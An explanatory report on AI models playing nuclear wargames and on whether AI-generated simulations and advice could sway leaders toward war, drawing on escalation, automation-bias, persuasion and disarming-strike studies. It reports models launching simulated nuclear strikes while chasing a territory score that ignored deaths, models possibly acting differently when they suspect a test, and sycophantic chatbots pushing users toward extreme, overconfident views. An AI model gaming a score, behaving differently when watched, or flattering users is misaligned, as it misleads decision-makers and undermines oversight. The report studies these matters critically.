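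Touchent's experiment, which changed only the language, supports some version of this idea. When Claude Sonnet reasoned about the unnecessary strike in Japanese, it used moral vocabulary in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 43 per cent in English. It launched in 1 of the 13 English runs that contained such words and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, though no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. But training texts cannot explain why the same model behaves so differently in Payne's games with and without a deadline.

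The goals of the game explain those swings better. When League and Dawson changed Red's objective, nuclear use followed. GPT-5.2's reasoning also supports this explanation. Late in one deadline game, it wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)", which suggests it was playing for a score that did not include the simulated deaths it was about to cause. Nobody has yet repeated Payne's tournament with a score that counts deaths, though the experiment would be inexpensive and informative.

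Goals don't fully explain the models' behavior either, because models with identical goals behaved differently. When Touchent's game was played in English with the sides level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Most likely, the game determines how much escalation is rewarded, and training determines how readily a particular model pursues that reward.

The list of available moves probably affects the models' choices less than critics suppose. Six of Payne's 30 rungs count as tactical nuclear use or higher, so a player choosing at random would pick one 20 per cent of the time, more often than any of his models did. Two of the five options in Jensen's benchmark were nuclear, and the models chose them much less often than the 40 per cent expected by chance. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of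 escalation answers and mostly proposed combinations of the existing options. A list can still distort results by leaving out moves that end real crises, such as a private message or a trade.

The models may also recognise that they are being tested. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real, while Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. So at least some of the launches in his study came from models that would not have discussed the question if it had looked real.

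Recent models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, which could make them more or less likely to escalate. A model that takes the crisis for a game may launch nuclear weapons freely because nobody will die, while one that thinks its developers are checking its conduct may show more restraint than it otherwise would. Researchers could run the same crisis labelled as a game, labelled as real and without a label, and compare the results. But a model that has learned to expect tests has good reason to doubt the label, which would make the comparison unreliable.

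### Do these games reveal anything about leaders?

Panda and Reddie think most of the public debate about these experiments rests on a category error. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure. Its value comes from observing how the players reason, argue and misread one another, and from hearing them explain their choices afterwards. If software plays both sides, there is no human judgment to study, so the results are data about language models and are of little use for understanding a nuclear crisis in which people make the decisions. They would rather use AI in supporting roles in games that people play.

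They do not dismiss Payne, who describes his own subject as "machine psychology". They object to two popular readings of his work: that it proves AI would escalate a real crisis, and that it shows armies can replace human players with cheap automated ones. (They also credit Payne with the idea that human feedback makes models escalate. He argues nearly the opposite, that it restrains them until the pressure becomes too great.)

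Payne proposes calibrating the models by establishing where they reason as people do and where they don't. If researchers can do that, the models could play thousands of games that would otherwise be impractical. But calibration needs human results for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues found that the models matched the experts on between nine and 16 of 21 actions, and could tell which ones only because 214 people had already played the game.

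Keay replies that prediction is the wrong standard, and that AI can map the routes a crisis might take without predicting which it will take. This is a good defence of using AI players to find possibilities. Schelling valued games because they turned up things that no analyst would have listed, and if experts judge a surprising move feasible, it does not matter whether a person or a program made it. But the defence does not work for Keay's main findings, that nuclear use usually stays limited and that victory is rare. These are claims about frequency, which depend on the simulated leaders behaving like real ones.

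League and Dawson, by contrast, expect AI systems to inform national security decisions at every level, so they think a realistic game has to include AI. On this view, Panda and Reddie's conclusion is a weaker objection than it seems. If advisers in two capitals consult language models during a crisis, a model's tendency to recommend a strike as a deadline approaches is part of that crisis, and experiments like Payne's are the way to discover it. The experimenters would have to test the exact model, instructions and software in use, because GPT-5.2's record shows that little carries over from one set-up to another.

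Games that mix people with AI players at least partly avoid the category error. In the crisis game at George Mason University, the National Security Institute found that the AI side, which played Russia, put sustained pressure on the human decision-makers. Those officials' responses are the kind of human data Panda and Reddie want, although the officials were facing a simulated Russia.

Researchers could directly test the category-error argument for nuclear decisions by giving AI models the scenarios from the old American war games that Pauly studied, in which the human players generally held back from using nuclear weapons. If the models launched where those players had not, that would be strong evidence against using them to stand in for leaders. If the models held back for similar reasons, they would have matched people who were playing a game, and Levine's doubts about how well such players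 represent leaders in a real crisis would also apply to the models.

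## Do people change their judgment on the advice of an AI?

No study has measured whether an AI simulation changed a sitting leader's belief about winning a war, because leaders do not take part in such experiments and governments keep their crisis briefings secret. Researchers have instead tested officers, cadets, policy experts and members of the public, mostly on much smaller decisions, such as whether an aircraft is hostile.

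These experiments look for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. In 2003 two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame them partly on errors in the missiles' automated identification of aircraft and partly on a practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

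### Officials and experts in simulated crises

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, ran a workshop in which former military advisers, strategic analysts, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with an AI tool that gave them warnings and predictions. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that participants tended to accept the tool's output when it matched their own views and disregard it when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking", one of them said. Few groups thought a user would stop to ask what the tool's assumptions were or how to detect an error in it.

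Selective trust of this kind can raise a leader's confidence even if the simulation is unbiased. Suppose a leader puts the chance of victory at 60 per cent, and a simulation is equally likely to produce evidence that should raise the estimate to 70 or lower it to 50. A leader who accepts good news and dismisses bad news will end up at either 70 or 60, an average of 65, which is five points higher than before the simulation.

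Pogrebna and Paul do not say how many times the tool changed a decision, and much of their report records what participants thought leaders would do in a real crisis. The report is better evidence of what experienced people worry about than of how much the tool influenced them. The participants also came from the network's programme for younger leaders, and none of them was accountable to a country for the result.

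In *Algorithmic Stability*, a pair of games from early 2023, CSIS varied only what the players knew about the enemy's AI. No player received advice from an AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival threatening Green's ally. CSIS gave randomly chosen players an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the others that these were unknown. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated from a standoff to limited missile strikes and then to large conventional attacks, including some on Green's early-warning radars.

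In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups put about the same pressure on Purple overall, but players who knew what its AI could do chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times for players who did not know. They chose medium-strength responses 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the other group. In later rounds, the groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. After the large attacks, the players who did not know what the AI could do hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons.

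CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but a game with 29 players could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. The difference in the last round could also be luck. CSIS reports six statistical comparisons between the groups, and even if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, six independent tests would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Players also discussed their choices with others in the same room, so one forceful person could have influenced a whole group.

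The result is still plausible, and it would mean that fear of an enemy's AI can affect leaders who never consult an AI themselves. Some players also discussed confusing the software that helped Purple's leaders analyse the crisis. A leader who relies on a simulation would have to consider that the enemy may have tampered with its data.

In the George Mason University game described earlier, the National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against officials. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the officials had to decide whether it was a commercial project or a military encroachment. ChatGPT could influence that judgment through Russia's moves, but it was not advising the officials.

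*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The military will draw its generals and admirals from this group. In October 2023, the officers read randomly assembled descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for AI with moderate precision and 0.70 for AI with the highest precision. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it.

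The officers rated technology based on the ground, in the air or in space. Lushenko presents their ratings as evidence about strategic decisions, but nobody asked the officers whether they would believe an AI's estimate of how a war would end. If their respect for precision carries over to such estimates, it could be misplaced, because testers cannot check the accuracy of a simulated nuclear war as they can a drone's.

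### Soldiers approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) has a much larger military sample of 2,015 Israeli personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), who did the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was especially large when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

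Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. This finding helps correct the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But the team compared two sources of advice, so the results show only which one people trusted more. The participants may have relied heavily on both.

The effect of detail may be less reassuring for simulations than for targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, explanations made people evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. In targeting, a good explanation points to evidence that an officer can examine. A language model can produce pages of detail about a simulated war, including times, losses and the enemy leader's reasons, but none of it is evidence because the war has not happened.

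Press reports from Gaza described very different behaviour. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recounts testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that people sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target from Lavender, an AI system, before approving a strike. Rautenbach notes that the account remains largely unverified, and Kahn and colleagues think it was probably wrong. They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

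The experiment and the testimony could both be accurate, because the soldiers had a queue of targets and a commander who had already approved the system, and the volunteers in the experiment had neither. As Kahn and colleagues point out, staff can make bad decisions without any bias of their own if their army's procedures require them to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. A head of state has more freedom than these soldiers to reject advice, but is also deciding whether to go to war rather than whether to approve a strike during one.

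### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden.

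After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

People changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations, but this understates the influence of the advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it would have contradicted about half of all first answers. If people hardly ever changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they switched in almost half of the disagreements. They had good reason to switch, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

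Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered less than one might expect. People followed the human's advice slightly more than the AI's when the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI's more when the adviser was still in testing.

Trust in the AI varied with experience, but not linearly. The table gives the estimated probability that a person would change an answer after advice from the AI.

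| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the peak by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In this explanation, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to check it. The results fit this, but changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. Also, only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is little evidence about people at the top of the knowledge scale.

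A president who hears a lot about AI but rarely uses it might be near the peak. But the differences are only three to ten percentage points, and the researchers collected the data in 2022, when few people had used a language model. The participants also had to decide alone and within seconds, whereas a president considering a war would usually have advisers and more time.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Across all trials, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the earlier participants in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice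 scores. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also had higher practice scores, at 77 per cent compared with 52 per cent for the public. Adjusting for those scores does not rule out the possibility that West Point admits people who are already harder to mislead.

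The cadets could also check the AI's answer. The analysis of mistakes covered only the easier rounds, in which every participant could compare the aircraft with a guide. An officer who reads that an invasion will succeed in 72 per cent of cases has no such guide, so the skill that protected the cadets may not help much.

### A false nuclear warning

*AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested a task closer to nuclear decision-making, though its participants held less powerful positions. The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had under two minutes to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether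 North Korea had launched.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly mild, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched one, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those whose AI had made an obvious error in an earlier crisis.

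The gap is large but is based on few people. The percentages represent 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44, or 113 participants in all. About two-thirds of them had no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same warning from a human, so the experiment can't rule out that any adviser with a good record would have had the same effect.

The experiment suggests how trust in an AI adviser could grow and why it might not shrink. Participants came to trust the adviser after four crises, and officials may use the same language model for years to draft memos and check budgets. They could come to trust its forecasts of war because it does well at work they can check. Participants became sceptical again after seeing the adviser fail once, but officials could not see that a forecast about a nuclear war was wrong unless the war took place.

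### Persuasion and agreement

A language model can argue and answer objections, which makes its advice stronger than a recommendation on a screen. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. After a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about the evidence, their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. AI advice can therefore change firm beliefs, in this case for the better.

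The same ability works for false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A briefing based on thousands of simulated wars could include a great many such claims. Leaders may be harder to persuade than the participants, who had no staff to contradict the model and little to lose by changing their minds.

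Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations about political topics with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the ones that challenged them were highly biased.

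This is the most direct evidence that agreeable models make users more certain and more extreme, and it matches the selective trust that Pogrebna and Paul describe. Nobody has shown that the effect extends from political opinions to estimates of military success. If it does, it could matter a great deal, because the more overconfident players in Johnson's wargame experiment were more likely to attack.

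### How a result could reach a leader who never uses the system

In his article for RUSI, Keay imagines AI analysts as an enlarged national security staff that could examine millions of scenarios instead of a handful. No president could read that many, so somebody would have to decide what the president sees.

Leaders would receive much of an AI's advice through staff briefings. Participants in the European Leadership Network workshop said from experience that military and intelligence staff may offer what they think their leaders want to hear. An aide who knows that the president favours an attack could ask a model why the attack would work, receive an agreeable answer and pass it on as the staff's assessment. The president would take this as a second opinion, even though the aide had based the question on the president's own view.

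Such a briefing could also remove the distrust seen in the Israeli experiment. Those participants knew which information came from an AI, and they were more willing to act on information from a human officer. If a general presents a simulation's result without mentioning its source, the president has no reason to trust it less for coming from an AI.

A result could also reach the president as a single number. Workshop participants worried that decision-makers would treat an AI's "likelihood estimates" as objective truth, and one pointed out that a low predicted probability of conflict could tempt them to take more risks. The number could also be a projected death toll. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose.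 Some people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians might also support it if the alternative killed millions. A simulation could supply these projections. If it exaggerated how many people would die without a nuclear strike, the president could come to see the strike as the lesser evil.

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* applies survey research of this kind to the choice a president might make. It is reasonable to worry that a president could be similarly suggestible, but the respondents were ordinary Americans who knew that nobody would die because of their answers.

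Finally, staff could show the president one run as if it were typical. A vivid transcript could make that run seem more probable than it is, as Levine said of games. Staff could also mislead the president without being dishonest. Suppose an attack succeeds in half of all runs, and ten offices each run the simulation 20 times. There is a 45 per cent chance that at least one office will see a success rate of 70 per cent or more by luck. If only the office with the highest success rate asks for a meeting, the president will hear a misleading result even if that office reports it accurately.

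### Will leaders defer to an AI about war?

Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, thinks much of the concern about AI and nuclear war is misplaced. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that political leaders, who have plenty of confidence in themselves, would not hand over the most important decision of their lives or blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment.

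He adds that an elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would face a public outcry, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share such decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Singer thinks they agreed easily because neither would have considered giving it that authority. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

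Singer's argument about delegation is mostly convincing. The Soviet Union did develop an automated launch system, the "dead hand", but it was meant for use when the leaders might already be dead. The experiments also give some support to his point about self-confidence. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice answer right changed their answers after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

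But self-confidence protects leaders only from advice they disagree with. A confident leader who already thinks a war is winnable has no reason to resist a simulation that supports this view, and the findings on selective trust and sycophancy suggest it would make the leader more certain.

An AI's advice can influence even a leader who is sceptical of it. In the earlier bargaining example, with a prize worth 100 and a war that costs each side 15, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.30. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.70 and B puts its own at 0.55. The sum is 1.25, so a deal is still possible. B's leader then sees a simulation that gives B a 0.85 chance, but distrusts AI and gives the result only one-fifth of the weight. B's estimate still rises to 0.61, which brings the sum to 1.31 and rules out a deal. The example deliberately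 uses numbers close to the limit. If the two governments' estimates were far from it, the same simulation would not change whether a deal was possible.

Singer would probably accept much of this, since he also argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. He calls self-deception the most dangerous kind of deception. He notes that before 1914, the belief that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker helped drive the rush to war. In fact, they favoured the defender. A leader who thought their military AI was 85 per cent better than the enemy's might feel invincible.

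Singer also warns that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis and dropped them after longer discussion. A simulation that finishes in minutes could supply the first idea, and leaders could settle on it before anyone has had time to find fault with it.

It is less clear whether AI advice generally pushes leaders towards war. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that AI decision support may make nuclear decision-makers more aggressive by speeding up decisions to use force. The thesis experiment fits this claim, but its supposed AI recommended an attack, so it could not show what would happen if an AI recommended waiting.

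Rautenbach proposes testing whether AI advice changes people's judgment with experimental wargames that run the same crisis many times, with and without the advice. Researchers could study players' beliefs as well as their actions by asking them, before and after the advice, how likely they were to win, what they expected to lose and what settlement they would accept. A third group could receive identical advice from a human, which would show whether advice has a different effect when it comes from an AI.

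## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike look winnable?

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. If even three missiles survive, the attacker may lose three cities. A wrong simulation result could probably do more harm here than for any other plan, because a leader who expects little retaliation may think a ruinous war is worth fighting, as in the earlier bargaining example.

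Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real enemy, so confidence in it has to come from models and from tests of the parts. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) describes how the United States tested its land-based missiles. A new type typically made 25 to 30 test flights from California to an atoll in the Pacific, followed by five to ten a year. Even if 30 flights in a row succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9.5 per cent. The flights also could not reveal errors specific to the route to the Soviet Union, such as those caused by a small mistake in the assumed pull of gravity along the way or by unusual winds over the targets.

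### How one number changes the result

Suppose the enemy has 100 missiles and the attacker has the same chance, k, of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is k^100.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | The same, if there is a 10% chance that the attacker's picture is wrong |
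| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 3 | 5% | 4% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 90% |

Raising the assumed chance of destroying each target from 97 to 99.9 per cent turns a strike that would almost certainly fail into one with a nine in ten chance of complete success.

On paper, planners can quite easily reach a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, and three warheads succeed or fail independently, all three will fail only once in 1,000 attempts. But warheads aimed at the same silo share some errors. Suppose the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting each silo's position wrong, which would make all three warheads miss. The chance of destroying a given silo then falls to 98.9 per cent, and the chance of destroying every silo in a group of 100 falls from 90 per cent to 33 per cent.

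Bunn and Tsipis challenged a calculation that alarmed Washington in the late 1970s. On the usual assumptions, one Soviet warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying an American missile silo and two had an 86 per cent chance, so 2,000 warheads could destroy nearly 90 per cent of the 1,000 silos. If a quarter of Soviet missiles failed, the figure for two warheads dropped to 72 per cent. After also considering errors that many warheads would share and how the first explosions tend to wreck warheads arriving later, Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not reasonably count on destroying much more than half of the silos.

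If the attacker has a missile defence, the planner must also assume how well it works. If the strike has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each missile, a defence that stops 90 per cent of the survivors raises the chance that nothing lands on the attacker from 5 per cent to 74 per cent.

The assumption that targets are independent matters just as much. Suppose the only thing that could go wrong is a fault in the attacker's communications that would spare all 100 missiles. A 97 per cent chance of destroying each missile is then also a 97 per cent chance of destroying them all, with a 3 per cent chance that all survive. On average, three missiles survive whether or not the failures are independent. An aide could therefore use the same estimate for each missile to report a 5 per cent chance of complete success if failures are independent, or a 97 per cent chance if they all share one cause.

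The last column of the table allows for a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has misunderstood the enemy's forces, for example by missing a submarine, and that at least one missile survives as a result. The chance of complete success then cannot exceed 90 per cent, however good the weapons are. Running the simulation more times does not reduce this risk, because it comes from model error. With a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each missile, about 905 of 1,000 runs would end without retaliation, although the true chance of complete success is 81 per cent.

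War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* shows how precise such results can look. In its simulations of Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, the heaviest left 102 missiles intact, plus or minus nine. That margin doesn't account for errors in the assumed accuracy of Russian missiles. Such errors would hardly affect the conclusion that the attack would fail to disarm the United States, because it would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

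### The 2006 model of an American first strike

The best-known public model of a disarming strike is older than language models. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) simulated a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. (MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.) The simulation supported their claim that the United States might soon be able to disarm Russia or China, which they called "nuclear primacy". They made this claim because American weapons had steadily improved, Russia's forces had decayed and China was modernising slowly.

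In the model, the United States fired 2,890 warheads at 799 targets. Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons, and Russia could not launch anything before the first warheads arrived. Lieber and Press expected a strike on an alerted Russian force to fail.

James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, objected that these assumptions largely determined the result. His letter appears in Lantis, Sauer and colleagues' *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), an exchange between Lieber and Press and their critics. If the model had given Russia the same advantages, Wirtz wrote, it would have shown Russian primacy. He also argued that a president would seldom have a reason to attack and a good opportunity at the same time. In quiet times there would be no reason to attack, and in a crisis Russia would send submarines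 to sea and move its mobile missiles. He estimated that the attack would kill or injure about 25 million Russians even if it went perfectly.

Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, disputed Lieber and Press's claims about Russia. He wrote that about half of the land-based missiles Russia might keep would probably be mobile, and that outsiders knew very little about how often they left their bases. Lieber and Press had described the newest Russian missile as held back by failed tests, but only one of its 15 flights had failed. They had also suggested that gaps in Russian radar coverage over the Pacific would probably keep Russia's leaders from knowing of an attack until the warheads exploded. Podvig called this "simply impossible", since missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach all the targets.

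Lieber and Press replied that they had varied the accuracy and reliability of American weapons and reported the results. That was good practice, but it did not answer the main objections, which were about warning and readiness.

The critics also doubted that any president would attempt such a strike. Tom Sauer, another of the letter writers, thought a single nuclear weapon that was certain to survive would deter the United States. Lieber and Press answered that leaders had taken bigger gambles than the loss of one city, citing Germany, which lost more than two million people after invading France in 1914. They added that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, the key question Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs was whether a surprise attack could still disarm the Soviet Union without retaliation. But few leaders who started wars as ruinous as Germany's expected such losses, so the German example is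 better evidence of how badly leaders can underestimate risk than of how much they knowingly accept. An optimistic simulation would encourage the same mistake.

### Could AI find every missile?

AI could make a disarming strike more feasible in reality, as well as in simulations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out both sides of the argument. (Horowitz, who also worked on the nine-country experiment, was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024.) On land, drones could watch the trucks that carry mobile missiles, while software combines their images with other intelligence almost immediately. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way out. Software could also suggest where to search for submarines and help track them once found.

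Horowitz gives equally specific reasons for doubt. To disarm an enemy on land, an attacker would have to track all the trucks at once, across a possibly very large country, and pass their positions to weapons that would take time to arrive. If they took 15 minutes, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometres of its reported position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys trucks within three kilometres would cover only 9 per cent of that area. Roads would limit where the truck could go, and weapons that could change course in flight would help further, but the attacker would still have to destroy every truck.

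Decoys would make a disarming strike harder. If the enemy hides 50 real launchers among hundreds of dummies, and the software has a 99 per cent chance of recognising each real one, the chance of recognising all 50 is about 61 per cent. The attacker could instead fire at everything, but would need many more weapons.

The obstacles to tracking submarines are mostly physical. Underwater drones have to be quiet and stay out for a long time, but they are small, have limited power and cannot easily send messages through water. Horowitz thinks that even watching the known passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve, not just AI. He concedes that the danger would be greater if AI and these other technologies advance faster than most experts assume. Better software alone would not remove most of his objections, but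 AI that sped up engineering research might.

The sceptics have the better case on whether an attacker could be sure of finding every nuclear weapon, since missing one submarine could make the strike fail. They have less reason to be confident about what leaders will believe. Horowitz expects a technology to be most dangerous early on, when people think it works better than it does. He warns that armed forces might then take more risks in a crisis because they believe AI has given them a surveillance advantage. A simulation built in that period could use the same exaggerated belief as an input.

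### What confidence did to 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people behave when they think they can stop an enemy from launching. Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. Some teams were told that they had an "exploit", a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and block launches for a time. Other teams were told that the neighbour had an exploit against them. The rest were told both things or neither.

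In the more violent of two scenarios, after the neighbour had invaded, 21 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. That is about eight of the 50 teams with an exploit, compared with none of the 47 without one. If the exploit made no difference, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance of all eight being teams with an exploit. The results contradict a common theory that vulnerable teams should be the most dangerous because they might fire their weapons before losing control of them.

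Exploits also led to other attacks. In that scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, and only four planned to attack without one. The other 19 combined it with something else, such as air strikes. One of those 19 intended to break into the command system and then "use conventional attacks to destroy Other Country's nuclear weapons".

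Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That is only partly convincing, because players were told in their briefing that the exploit had a high probability of success and so had good reason to trust it. Better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams told they had no access to the neighbour's system still included a cyberattack on it in their plans.

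Among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability restrained their use of nuclear weapons. But some teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating launches or giving junior commanders the authority to fire. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, so an enemy who used an exploit to prevent a nuclear launch could have caused one.

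The players made a single move in each scenario and had no live opponent, so none of them saw an attack go wrong. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit far more powerful than real ones are likely to be. The players received a briefing about a weapon rather than the results of a simulation. Nobody has tested whether a report that a strike succeeded in 90 per cent of runs would have the same effect, but such a report would give leaders similar information, apparently backed by more evidence.

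### An AI-run argument for using nuclear weapons first

At least one think tank has already used AI-run simulations to argue for planning the first use of nuclear weapons, though against an invasion force rather than an enemy's arsenal. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030. (Keay also wrote the RUSI article on simulations that mostly stayed limited.) The language model GPT-5.1 controlled both sides, using material from a 15-person tabletop exercise. Each version was run 100 times.

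| Version | American victory | All-out nuclear escalation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 21% | 2% |
| United States has more short-range and medium-range nuclear weapons in the region | 35% | Not stated in the text |
| United States uses nuclear weapons early against the invasion force | About 25% | 13.7% |

Early nuclear use raised the American victory rate by about four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 runs of each version. It raised the rate of all-out escalation by nearly 12 points, which probably was not due to chance. On these figures, ordering an early strike would improve a president's chance of victory little or not at all, and would make all-out escalation about seven times as likely.

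Keay and Peters acknowledge this danger. They found that a larger arsenal worked better than early use, and they also recommend stronger conventional forces. Yet they conclude, with little support from their own numbers, that nuclear first use "may represent the only viable option for America" to make up for weak conventional forces and a shallow defence industry.

### When a rival fears the simulation

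A simulated disarming strike can alarm a rival even if the simulation is wrong and nobody intends to carry out the strike. After Lieber and Press published their claims, Vladimir Putin vowed to raise defence spending to check American nuclear primacy. His defence minister suggested leaving the treaty that banned medium-range missiles, and other officials wanted to build long-range missiles faster. Lieber and Press cite these reactions in their reply to critics. But the officials were also responding to real American weapons and missile defences, so it is impossible to tell how much the published claims contributed.

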